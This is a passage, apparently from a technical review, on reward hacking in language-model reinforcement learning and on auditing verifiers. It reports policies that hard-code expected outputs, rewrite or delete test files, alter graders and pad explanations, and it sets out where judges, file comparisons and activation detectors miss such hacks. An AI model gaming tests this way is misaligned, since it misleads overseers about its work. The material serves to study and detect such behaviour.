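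That timing matters because hacking can take hold within a few steps. In another run by Cheng and colleagues, with doubled PRM rewards and an answer checker for some problems, the policy began producing long, repetitive responses that the checker marked as correct. The first unusual readings came at step 361, and training collapsed at step 365. A developer who measured uncertainty every 10 steps could have missed it. More frequent measurement might not have helped. The PRM's training data contained no such repetition and the PRM failed to detect it, and it is unknown whether its scores became less certain.

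### Agreement as the reward

Some methods use agreement among a policy's answers as the reward, which shows what happens when a policy optimises a confidence signal directly. In majority-vote training, the policy answers each problem several times, and every rollout that gives the most common answer receives a reward of 1. The method needs no answer key or separate verifier.

Even when the majority is wrong, many of the rewards can be right. If a share m of the rollouts gives a wrong majority answer and a share c gives the correct one, the reward is right for the remaining share:

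reward accuracy = 1 − m − c

Suppose eight rollouts on Tim's cable problem produce three wrong answers of 42, one correct answer of 34 and four other wrong answers. Majority voting wrongly rewards the three 42s and wrongly rejects the 34, but it correctly rejects the other four, so half of the rewards are right. At the start of one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because the wrong answers were so scattered.

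Training removes this protection by making the majority answer more common. If all eight rollouts eventually give the same incorrect answer, such as 42, agreement is perfect but every reward is wrong. Every advantage is then zero, so nothing corrects the mistake.

Gupta and Joshi report a run from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) in which the reward kept rising even though the share of rewards that were right dropped from roughly 0.80 to 0.48 in some 260 steps. If agreement was nearly complete by then, the policy had settled on wrong answers to about half of the problems. In the same study, every reward based only on the policy's own outputs eventually led to collapse on large training sets, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In another study, accuracy dropped from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

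The method can work well over short periods. On a small set of test problems, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. Training a policy to give its most common answer more often helps if that answer is usually right, but on problems where it is wrong, the training removes the correct minority answers.

Average accuracy can hide this loss. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, average accuracy stayed level or rose across three models, but the policies lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it on only 0.7%. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) measured the loss by having a PRM choose the best of 32 answers. Training on agreement lowered the accuracy of the chosen answers from 0.603 to 0.526, and it fell in all six runs. An exploration bonus recovered 56% of the loss.

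Confidence seems more useful for deciding where to apply a trusted check. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, providing correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method's classifiers chose those problems, but not when they were chosen at random.

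## Whether uncertainty warns of reward hacking in coding training

When a policy trains on programming problems, the reward usually comes from running its program against a test suite. The suite returns pass or fail, and running it again normally gives the same result, so repeated runs give no variation to estimate confidence from. The number of tests passed is no substitute, because a program that passes all three of its tests may still be wrong on every other input. A developer therefore has to estimate uncertainty from other sources.

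### Three ways to build the estimate

One way is to run the program against several independently written test suites and record how many it passes. Another is to have a judge read the program, without running it, and give a probability p that it is correct. The third is to measure the conflict between the judge and the tests:

conflict = |v − p|

Here v is 1 if the program passes the tests used for the reward and 0 if it fails.

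Suppose the task is to return the second-largest number in a list, ignoring repeats. The visible tests use the lists [3, 1, 2], [9, 7, 8] and [4, 6, 5]. Four programs pass:

- The first is correct.
- The second forgets to ignore repeats, so it returns 5 for [5, 5, 4].
- The third is a lookup table that stores the three expected answers and returns 0 for any other list.
- The fourth changes the grader so that every test passes.

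The developer also has five other suites, two of which include lists with repeats. With invented figures for the judge, the signals would be:

| Program | Other suites passed | Entropy over the other suites | Judge's p | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 of 5 | 0 bits | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Forgets repeats | 3 of 5 | 0.97 bits | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Lookup table | 0 of 5 | 0 bits | 0.02 | 0.98 |
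| Changed grader | 5 of 5 | 0 bits | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Entropy is highest for the honest mistake and zero for the lookup table, because all five suites reject the lookup table. The difference between a program's results on the visible suite and on the others is a more useful signal of reward hacking. Suites can also all miss the same bug. If one model wrote all five and included no tests with repeats, the second program would pass every suite.

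For any program that passes the visible tests, the conflict is 1 − p, so it ranks rewarded programs exactly as the judge's probability does. It adds information only for rejected programs, where a high p may indicate a faulty test. Because judges tend to be overconfident, a developer would also need labelled programs to choose a threshold.

### Weak tests and altered graders

The lookup table exploits weak tests. The grader works as intended but has no test that exposes the fault, so adding tests solves the problem. More tests do not help against a program that alters the grader if they run through the same altered grader, which is why the fourth program passes all five suites in the table.

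Developers can prevent or detect this kind of exploit by making the grader read-only, running the final program with a clean copy of the grader, or comparing the grader's files with the originals. These checks give a definite answer without an uncertainty estimate. However, a file comparison cannot detect the lookup-table program, because that program does not change the grader's files.

### What weak tests did to training

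Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how ordinary gaps in a test suite affect training. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and thresholds. In each of five pairs of runs, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct trained for 400 steps on the same 250 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset. One run in each pair used the original tests for the reward, about three per problem. The other used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem from MBPP+, an extended version of the dataset.

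Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. On held-out problems, where both groups were scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the extra tests were 0.20 points ahead (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). The original tests were weak and had inflated the reward, with little effect on what the models learned.

The policy did not learn to exploit the gaps in the tests more often. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 14.5% failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. On one problem with many false acceptances, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no single trick to reinforce, such as the "python" trigger in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Runs of 800 steps with two other model families showed no increase either,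 although a small one could easily have gone undetected in one of them. All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer tasks might behave differently.

The experiment also shows that a developer can't assume a program is wrong just because two test suites disagree about it. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests in the main experiment and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). Many of the others failed because an extra test was faulty, used an invalid input, enforced an arbitrary convention or hit a resource limit. Automatically generated tests may add to these false alarms. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution.

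The rate of disagreement, 15%, barely increased, which agrees with the held-out results. A developer would have been wrong to take it as a sign of growing exploitation, but one who watched only the trend would have missed the constant inflation of the reward.

Disagreement was more useful for finding weak suites before training. For each problem, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the problems' false acceptances during training. On problems the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

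### Judges reading rewarded programs

In an exploratory part of the study, Zhang tested whether judges that read the code without running it could identify the wrong programs that training had rewarded. AUROC for separating wrong programs from correct ones was about 0.96 for GPT-5.6 and 0.89 to 0.90 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 for program length alone. GPT-5.6 had previously reviewed part of the project's code, so the DeepSeek result is safer to rely on. Because every program had passed the original tests, these figures also measure how well disagreement between judge and tests identifies wrong programs.

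The policies that wrote these programs were far weaker than the judges. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, judged programs they had written themselves, AUROC was 0.62 and 0.64. It stayed between 0.59 and 0.64 when they judged each other's programs. Neither judge was clearly worse at assessing its own work, so the difficulty seems to come from the programs.

Suppose the scores of correct and wrong programs follow normal curves of equal width. A threshold that catches half of the wrong programs would then also flag about 3% of the correct ones at an AUROC of 0.90, and about 34% at 0.62.

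Even the lower figures may overstate how much the signal would help GRPO. For 85% of DeepSeek's false acceptances and 78% of MiMo's, there was no correct program for the same problem to compare with. The judges' scores may therefore reflect which problems have weak tests rather than which programs are wrong, and a score that differs only between problems would cancel out within each GRPO group.

These results show that a judge much stronger than the policy can find many wrongly rewarded programs. However, exploitation did not grow in Zhang's training runs, so the results do not show whether the judge's confidence would warn of reward hacking.

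### Listing labels instead of finding rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a weak check that policies learned to exploit. In its tasks, a model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a short logic program that gives a rule for telling them apart. A good answer might be that a train heads east if it has a red car. The usual checker tests only whether the program labels each train correctly, so a program that lists the eastbound trains by name passes without stating any rule.

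To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues check each program twice, once on the original task and once after renaming every train and car. A list of names fails the second check, while a real rule still passes. The two checks work like a pair of independent test suites, except that a disagreement here has a clear meaning. Renaming cannot break a rule about colour or length, so false alarms should be rare. The method would miss a program that identifies each train by its full set of attributes, since renaming leaves those unchanged.

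GPT-5-mini produced no such shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Together, all the models tested produced 40 shortcuts on the ten easier difficulty levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. Some programs disguised the list as a rule by naming specific cars, which might also make the list harder for a judge to recognise.

Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of the same model, changing only the checker. With the usual checker, a gap opened between the reward and the score after renaming. Gupta and Joshi report that it appeared at around step 250 and reached 3.5 out of 10 by step 500. Training with the renaming check kept the gap near zero. The renaming check revealed the divergence as it developed, which repeating the usual check could not have done.

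### Hacking learned from earlier training data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the model some numbers and a target, and asks for an arithmetic expression that uses every number once and equals the target. The model can edit both its solution file and the test file that grades it, and it receives the reward if the test file reports success. A separate calculation on the original numbers provides the trusted check.

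Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test file, as developers commonly do, but about 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating.

Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six before reinforcement learning. Two of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, began hacking within 100 steps, and more than 96% of their final solutions were hacks. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero, and the smaller models hacked much less. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and true accuracy reached about 78%, the highest of any condition tested on that model.

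In the two models that hacked most, reward rose while true accuracy fell. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that reward depends only on the total share of accepted solutions, so it can rise even as hacks replace correct solutions.

Uncertainty in the altered grader would have given no warning, because the hacked test file always reports success. Comparing files would have caught every hack, since cheating in this environment requires changing a file or the problem's numbers. Penalising the detected edits kept hacking below 20% while true accuracy continued to improve.

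The hacking also carried over to tasks where a file comparison would not help. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, 4% of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks before training. After training, that share was 41%. The hacks copied expected answers from the visible tests, much like the lookup table. GPT-5-nano identified them by reading the code and the visible and hidden tests. Its agreement with human labels was 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

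### Detectors for reward hacking

Detectors of reward hacking differ in what they measure, and only some of them provide evidence about the verifier's uncertainty.

| Detector | What it needs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading one attempt | the program or a record of the agent's work | the judge's own verdict, with a confidence if requested |
| Judge comparing ten attempts | several attempts, preferably most of them honest | how an attempt differs from the others |
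| Held-out tests | tests that the policy cannot see or change | behaviour on new inputs |
| File comparison | original copies of the grader's files | whether anyone changed them |
| Gradient fingerprint | the policy's weights and 32 inspected examples | how learning from the attempt would change the policy |
| Activation direction | the policy's activations and 60 pairs of sentences | resemblance to text about taking shortcuts |

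Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared three of these detectors on 154 hard programming problems. Coding agents could see most of the tests and edit the test files. The comparison gives actual rates of false alarms and misses:

- **Judge:** GPT-5 raised 3 false alarms in 308 submissions and missed 2 of the 12 hacks, for rates of about 1% and 17%. People reviewed only submissions that some detector had flagged or that looked suspicious, so the true miss rate could be higher.
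- **Held-out tests:** 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were hacks, three used rough shortcuts that did not solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. The tests also missed several shortcuts and a few hacks that passed everything.
- **File comparison:** Whenever Gemini deleted the test script, its solution was correct, and it seemed to be tidying up.

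Even a small false alarm rate matters when hacks are rare. Gabor and colleagues cite work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a GPT-5 judge had a false alarm rate of 4.6% and missed 16.7% of hacks. METR found hacks in 2.3% of GPT-5's runs. These rates would give about 19 correct alarms and 45 false ones in every 1,000 runs.

Faulty tests can also encourage hacking. On nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded answers 44% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the other 145 problems. Disagreement between the judge and the tests may therefore reveal a problem with the tests before one with the policy.

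Judges did much worse in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). Its 517 synthetic records of coding sessions average 26 messages each, and slightly more than half contain a hack, often a subtle one. The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hacked and honest sessions. GPT-5.2 scored 0.45 when it read one session at a time and 0.63 when it compared ten. On an evenly split set, random guessing would score about 0.50. Some judges scored poorly because they rarely flagged a session as hacked. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, flagged no honest sessions when it read them one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks.

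When the judges compared sessions, they became better at identifying the type of hack as the share of honest sessions rose from 25% to 90%. In training, a judge could compare the rollouts in a GRPO group, but this would help less as hacking spread through the group.

On the benchmark, the three best judges agreed on 90.9% of their verdicts, and individual judges gave the same verdict across repeated runs 90.1% of the time. Different models therefore disagreed no more than repeated runs of the same model. With agreement this high and the best macro-F1 at only 0.63, the judges must have missed many of the same hacks.

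Deshpande et al. and Gabor et al. both collected confidence figures from their judges, but they calculated their reported error rates from the yes-or-no verdicts alone. Zhang's AUROCs are therefore more direct evidence about a judge's confidence.

### Gradient fingerprints

The remaining two detectors examine the policy instead of the verifier. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look at how a response would change the policy if the policy were trained to repeat it. The method works as follows:

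1. Add a small set of trainable weights to five of the policy's layers.
2. For each response, calculate the gradient, which gives the change in those weights that would make the response more likely.
3. Compress the gradient into a shorter vector of fixed length, called the fingerprint.
4. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters and inspect the 16 responses nearest the centre of each, to decide which cluster represents hacking.
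5. Score each response by its squared distances to the hacking centre (d_h) and the honest centre (d_n):

score = exp(−d_h) / (exp(−d_h) + exp(−d_n))

The score runs from 0 to 1 but is not a calibrated probability. If the squared distance between the two centres is 0.5, a fingerprint exactly on the hacking centre scores only 0.62.

In the coding experiment, the prompt contained a disguised hint that gave away the answer. Wang and colleagues labelled a solution as a hack if it was correct with the right hint but failed with a wrong hint. At several points in training, gradient fingerprints identified hacks with an F1 of about 80%. A method that cuts the model's reasoning short to see how early it can answer reached about 60%, and a judge that read the reasoning reached only about 10%.

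The hacked programs in this experiment were correct, so even a perfectly calibrated correctness verifier would have accepted them with full confidence. Only information about the policy could reveal how it obtained them.

Wang and colleagues also used the scores to select solutions for further fine-tuning. This raised accuracy without the hint's help from 19.6% to 23.3%, while random selection lowered it to 15.9%. Training without leaked hints gave 36.5%. In their mathematics experiment, detection became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size.

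### A direction in the policy's activations

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let policies rewrite the tests for medium and hard LeetCode problems. They wrote pairs of sentences about subjects other than programming, one describing a shortcut and the other an honest approach. The average difference between the policy's activations on the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut" direction. They scored each rollout by how much its activations point in that direction. This score separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUROC of 0.97.

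Wu and Tang then used the score to reduce rewards. They standardised it within each group to give z, and changed the reward of any rollout with a z above zero to

r′ = r × (1 − α × sigmoid(z))

The sigmoid function is between 0.5 and 1 for positive z, so a successful hack keeps part of its reward when α is 1. Phi-4-mini still hacked 84.0% of the time at that setting. When α is 2, a successful hack gets a negative reward, which probably explains why hacking fell to 24.9%. A correct program that doesn't hack also gets a negative reward if its score is even slightly above average. However, accuracy hardly changed in training without access to the tests (15.0% compared with 15.2%).

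As the paper describes it, the method takes activations from the last token of the prompt, but these would be identical for every rollout in a group, so every z would be zero. Anyone reproducing the method would need to take them from the response instead.

Wu and Tang compared this method with blocking the shortcut direction while the policy writes, and with a penalty from Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged whether each rollout appeared to exploit the tests:

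| Method | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Phi-4-mini: accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B: hacking | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction blocked while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from the judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Reward reduced by shortcut score | **24.9%** | **12.0%** | **15.1%** | **5.1%** |

The judge penalty relies on disagreement between the judge and the tests, and uses the judge's verdict without a confidence estimate. It removed most of the hacking and came fairly close to the activation method, without access to the policy's activations. But rewriting a test is an easy hack to recognise, and the judge might do worse on subtle errors. The activation method could fail if a policy learned to hack without activating the shortcut direction, which has not been tested. Wu and Tang found that the direction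 stayed almost the same during reinforcement learning, but they checked only policies trained without the penalty.

The average shortcut score rose together with the rate of hacking, so it gave little early warning. Failed attempts were an earlier sign. From the first step, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but their programs could not pass even the rewritten versions. The policies then mostly went back to trying to solve the problems without changing the tests, earned little reward, and at around step 25 began replacing the tests with code that always passed. Comparing files only for rewarded programs would have missed most of the early attempts. Checking every rollout would have revealed them about 25 steps before hacking became dominant.

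## Auditing a verifier before and during a training run

An audit compares a verifier's scores with a trusted measure of quality. Before training, it shows whether the verifier ranks bad solutions above good ones. During training, the developer has to repeat the audit on the policy's rollouts, because the policy's mistakes change and the verifier may become worse at catching them.

### Scoring solutions of known quality

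The audit starts with a few dozen problems and several solutions to each, whose quality the developer already knows. The verifier scores them all, and two figures summarise the result:

- **Selection error:** the share of pairs in which the verifier gives the worse solution the higher score, with ties counting as half.
- **Signed gap:** the average of the verifier's score minus the true score. A positive gap means that the verifier errs towards acceptance.

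Suppose a verifier scores four responses to Tim's cable problem:

| Response | True score | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution (34) | 1 | 0.90 |
| Misread solution (42) | 0 | 0.40 |
| Correct solution to a different problem | 0 | 0.90 |
| One sentence promising to solve the problem | 0 | 1.00 |

Three pairs differ in true quality. The verifier ranks one correctly, ties another and reverses the third, so its selection error is (0 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5, no better than chance. The signed gap is +0.55.

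When true scores are only 0 or 1, selection error is 1 minus the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect solutions. It makes sense to compare only solutions to the same problem, as GRPO does, because otherwise a verifier could do well just by recognising easy problems.

The test set should include every exploit the developer knows of, such as empty responses, stock openings, padding and right answers reached through faulty steps. It should also include correct answers in unusual formats, to expose false rejections. A study cited by Gupta and Joshi gives a rough guide to the accuracy required. In that study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

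### An experiment with seven degraded verifiers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) tested whether selection error and the signed gap predict what happens in training. The model being trained had to explain access-policy decisions, such as why a system blocked an AI agent from sending an email. Each request combines features such as the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains credentials. A program can try all 124,416 possible combinations and calculate exactly which features mattered.

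A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. The exact reward for an explanation is

reward = 2PR / (P + R) − penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision

Precision, P, is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal set. Recall, R, is the largest share of any single minimal set that the explanation cites. One explanation in the study cited eight features, three of which belonged to a minimal set. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, which gave it a score of 0.55.

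The researchers then degraded this verifier in seven ways:

- **Outcome-only** rewards the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- **Sufficiency** rewards reasons that settle the decision, with no penalty for extra ones.
- **Recall-only** drops precision from the formula.
- **Noise** randomly flips whether each feature counts as cited.
- **Coarse categories** treat related features as the same.
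- **Stale policy** works from an access policy with one rule missing.
- **LLM judge** uses a Claude Haiku model, in place of a program, to read which features the explanation cites.

For the audit, they scored prepared explanations of 60 decisions. The explanations included faithful, incomplete, padded and irrelevant ones. They then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each verifier. They also scored every rollout with the exact reward, but didn't use those scores in training. The policy's true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

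| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps with no learning signal | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
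| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier cannot detect padding, because citing every feature always determines the decision. In its first run, the verifier's average score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite more features, an average of 7.5, up from 6.0 at the start. Its explanations became slightly shorter, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the padding.

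The outcome-only verifier failed differently, in that nearly every rollout stated the right decision and received the full reward, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the results with a formula:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that updated the policy

Damage is the loss in final true score compared with training on the exact reward. The fitted β was 1.81 for verifiers with a positive gap and 0.77 for those with a negative gap. The conclusion drawn from this, that errors towards acceptance do more harm, depends on including the share of steps. The sufficiency verifier and the verifier with 15% noise had similar selection errors and did about the same damage (0.20 and 0.23 in the two sufficiency runs, 0.19 and 0.22 in the two noise runs). The direction of the errors made a clearer difference to what a developer would have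 seen. The sufficiency verifier's scores were far above the true ones, while the noisy verifier's were about 0.15 too low, which would at least have led a developer to question them.

The researchers repeated the experiment in different software, with two models and eight configurations. The padding hack recurred, and training on the sufficiency verifier lowered the final true score in all ten runs, in seven of them by more than two standard errors. But the drop was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with an average of 0.22 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Verifiers with a positive gap again had the larger β, by a factor of 3.2, though the uncertainty interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The audit therefore seems better at predicting the kind of failure than its size. No model had more than 4 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved mathematics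 or general programming.

Training against the LLM judge did no measurable harm. The final true score was 0.865, close to the 0.871 average for the exact reward. At the start of training, the judge had scored the policy's explanations at 0.884, well above their true score of 0.731, so the researchers informally expected hacking. The audit's low selection error predicted the outcome better, probably because a uniform upward bias cancels out within a GRPO group. But the judge's task was easy, because it only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and a program supplied with the right reasons handled the rest of the grading. A judge of proofs also has to work out what is correct. This was also a single run, so it is weak evidence that LLM judges are safe in general.

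The trusted check can also miss padding if it relies on a combined score. In tests on real access policies, the padded policy had the highest combined score of any version, 0.779, because its recall of 0.965 outweighed a precision of only 0.702. Recording precision and recall separately would have exposed the padding.

### What to log during training

For each audited rollout, a developer should log the reward, the verifier's uncertainty, the trusted check's result, the training step and the probability of selecting that rollout for audit. These records show how far reward exceeds true quality, how often the verifier wrongly accepts or rejects, and whether its uncertainty is higher when it accepts a wrong rollout than when it accepts a correct one.

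The technical report on *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a pair of language models, describes regular audits of this kind throughout training. A grader also compared the rollouts in each group and gave confirmed hacks zero reward before advantages were calculated. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts, but that figure excludes any hacks the grader missed.

### Why early calibration goes stale

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models as judges of one another's solutions. The judges recognised most correct solutions whoever wrote them, but they caught a smaller share of the wrong solutions written by stronger models. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Harder problems cannot explain the drop, because the comparison used the same problems for every model. Weaker models often contradicted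 themselves, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

Suppose a policy solves half of its problems and the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions. If the verifier's catch rate, the share of wrong solutions it rejects, is 0.68 at the start of training, it accepts 47.5 correct and 16 wrong solutions out of every 100, so 75% of its acceptances are right. If the catch rate then falls to 0.17, it accepts 41.5 wrong solutions, and only 53% of its acceptances are right. A confidence of 75%, accurate at the start, would now be 22 points too high. J, the share of the learning signal that remains, would fall from 0.63 to 0.12.

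Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training. Gupta and Joshi consider the same drift within a training run plausible but not yet measured directly. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) reports direct evidence from image generation, where a fixed verifier agreed less and less with an external panel as the policy changed. Updating the verifier on its own labels helped only briefly, and the peak correlation with the panel fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. New labels therefore have to come from outside the verifier.

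Fresh rollouts can also make a sound verifier look bad. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) considers a verifier that checks only one of a task's requirements:

AUROC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

Here q is the share of failed solutions that meet the requirement the verifier checks. A_own is the verifier's AUROC for telling successes from failures that violate this requirement, and A_cross is its AUROC for telling successes from the other failures. Suppose a verifier checks arithmetic, with an A_own of 0.95 and an A_cross of 0.5. If 20% of failed solutions have sound arithmetic, its overall AUROC is 0.86. If the policy improves at arithmetic and that share rises to 90%, the overall AUROC falls to 0.55, even though the verifier checks arithmetic as well as before.

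In these experiments, retraining the verifier on the new rollouts made it worse at verification, and adding examples of the old failures back into the data prevented this. A developer should therefore test the verifier on the original test set as well as on each fresh sample.

### What verifier feedback alone can reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026) proves that some kinds of monitoring cannot work without outside information. The proof assumes that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct response. The monitor has access to everything produced in training, including rollouts, rewards, weights and gradients, but to no other evidence of correctness.

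A verifier could accept exactly the same responses in two cases, one where they are all correct and one where some are hacks. The rewards would be identical, so the updates, later rollouts and logs would be too. A monitor that works only from this record and raises the alarm 90% of the time in the case with hacks must also raise it 90% of the time in the case without them. Even if the developer knows that hacks exist, no monitor is guaranteed to identify them from the record, and no adjustment based on the record is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers.

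The argument also seems to apply to an uncertainty estimate calculated from the verifier's own outputs, since that estimate would be the same in both cases. This rules out a general guarantee, but a monitor may still work in practice if it draws on outside information, such as the knowledge that "Happy Birthday" does not solve a geometry problem. Likewise, an uncertainty estimate can be useful if an audit has shown that it tracks errors on the current policy's rollouts.

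The paper also shows how audits can correct training. Let h be the probability of producing an audited hack, ∇h the direction in the policy's weights that increases it fastest, and g the direction that increases acceptance fastest. The correction added to each update is

−λ × (∇h − [(g · ∇h) / (g · g)] × g)

The first term makes audited hacks less likely. The second removes the part of this change that would alter how fast total acceptance grows. Since accepted responses are either correct or hacks, the correction moves probability from hacks to correct responses. The guarantee requires that the audits cover all the hacks the policy produces and that λ is large enough to outweigh the reward's push towards hacks.

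In a test with Qwen2-0.5B, the model had to replace every digit in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% of all responses were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter of accepted responses were audited. This was a favourable case because hacks were common from the start and a quarter of the responses contained many of them.

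Random selection lets a developer estimate the total number of hacks from a sample. If each response has a 25% chance of being audited, each hack found counts as four in the estimate. If the developer audits only rollouts with uncertain verifier scores, the estimate omits hacks with confident scores because they have no chance of being selected.

### How many hacks a limited audit finds

Suppose 200 of 10,000 rollouts are hacks and the developer can inspect 1,000. A random 1,000 would contain about 20 hacks. If 60% of the hacks are among the 1,000 most uncertain rollouts, inspecting those finds 120. If the policy has learned to produce hacks that the verifier accepts with high confidence, perhaps only 3% are among them, and inspecting them finds 6. Selecting by uncertainty finds more hacks than random selection only if the most uncertain tenth of rollouts contains more than a tenth of the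 hacks.

Far fewer random checks are enough just to discover that hacking is happening. If a share h of rollouts are hacks, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of meeting at least one is

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − h), rounded up

For h = 0.02 this gives 149. For rarer hacks it is roughly 3/h, or about 1,500 checks at a rate of 0.2%.

Hacks can also be concentrated in a few tasks. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports an audit of 4,352 records of attempts by a model for office work. The audit confirmed four hacks, all on the same task. Samples should therefore cover many tasks, and a confirmed hack is a reason to check every other rollout on that task.

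### Choosing labels by their effect on training

Active label buying offers indirect evidence on whether uncertainty is a good guide to which cases to check. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, which combines bought correct answers with the policy's consensus answers, the value of a label is the distance between two lists of advantages for the group, one calculated with the correct answer and the other with the most common one:

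value = √(sum over rollouts of (correct advantage − assumed advantage)²)

Suppose seven of eight rollouts on the cable problem answer 42 and one gives the correct answer, 34. Rewarding the majority reverses every advantage, so the label's value is 5.66, the maximum for eight rollouts, but the entropy of the answers is only 0.54 bits. If three rollouts answer 42, one answers 34 and four give other answers, all different, the entropy rises to 2.41 bits but the value falls to 4.55. Labeling the highest-entropy problems first would therefore prioritize the less harmful case.

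The paper compared several ways of choosing problems when training Qwen3 models. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Correct answers bought for | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problems | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| Random 20% | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| 20% with the highest entropy | 22.53 | 31.54 | 36.88 |
| 20% with the highest true value | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
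| 20% with the highest predicted value, other doubtful problems dropped | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| All problems | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

Choosing by entropy was no better than random for two of the three models. Choosing by true value, which a developer can't know in advance, added 2.8 and 4.1 points over random for the two larger models. The full method did better still, but much of its advantage probably came from dropping problems with doubtful labels, which the other methods kept. Entropy here measured disagreement among the policy's answers, so a verifier's uncertainty might do better or worse.

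*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) applies similar reasoning to reward hacking in code. It prioritizes groups in which the fewest rollouts pass the ordinary tests. If one rollout out of eight passes, its advantage is +2.65. If seven pass, each has an advantage of only +0.38, so it could take seven checks to remove as much undeserved reinforcement as one check removes in the first group.

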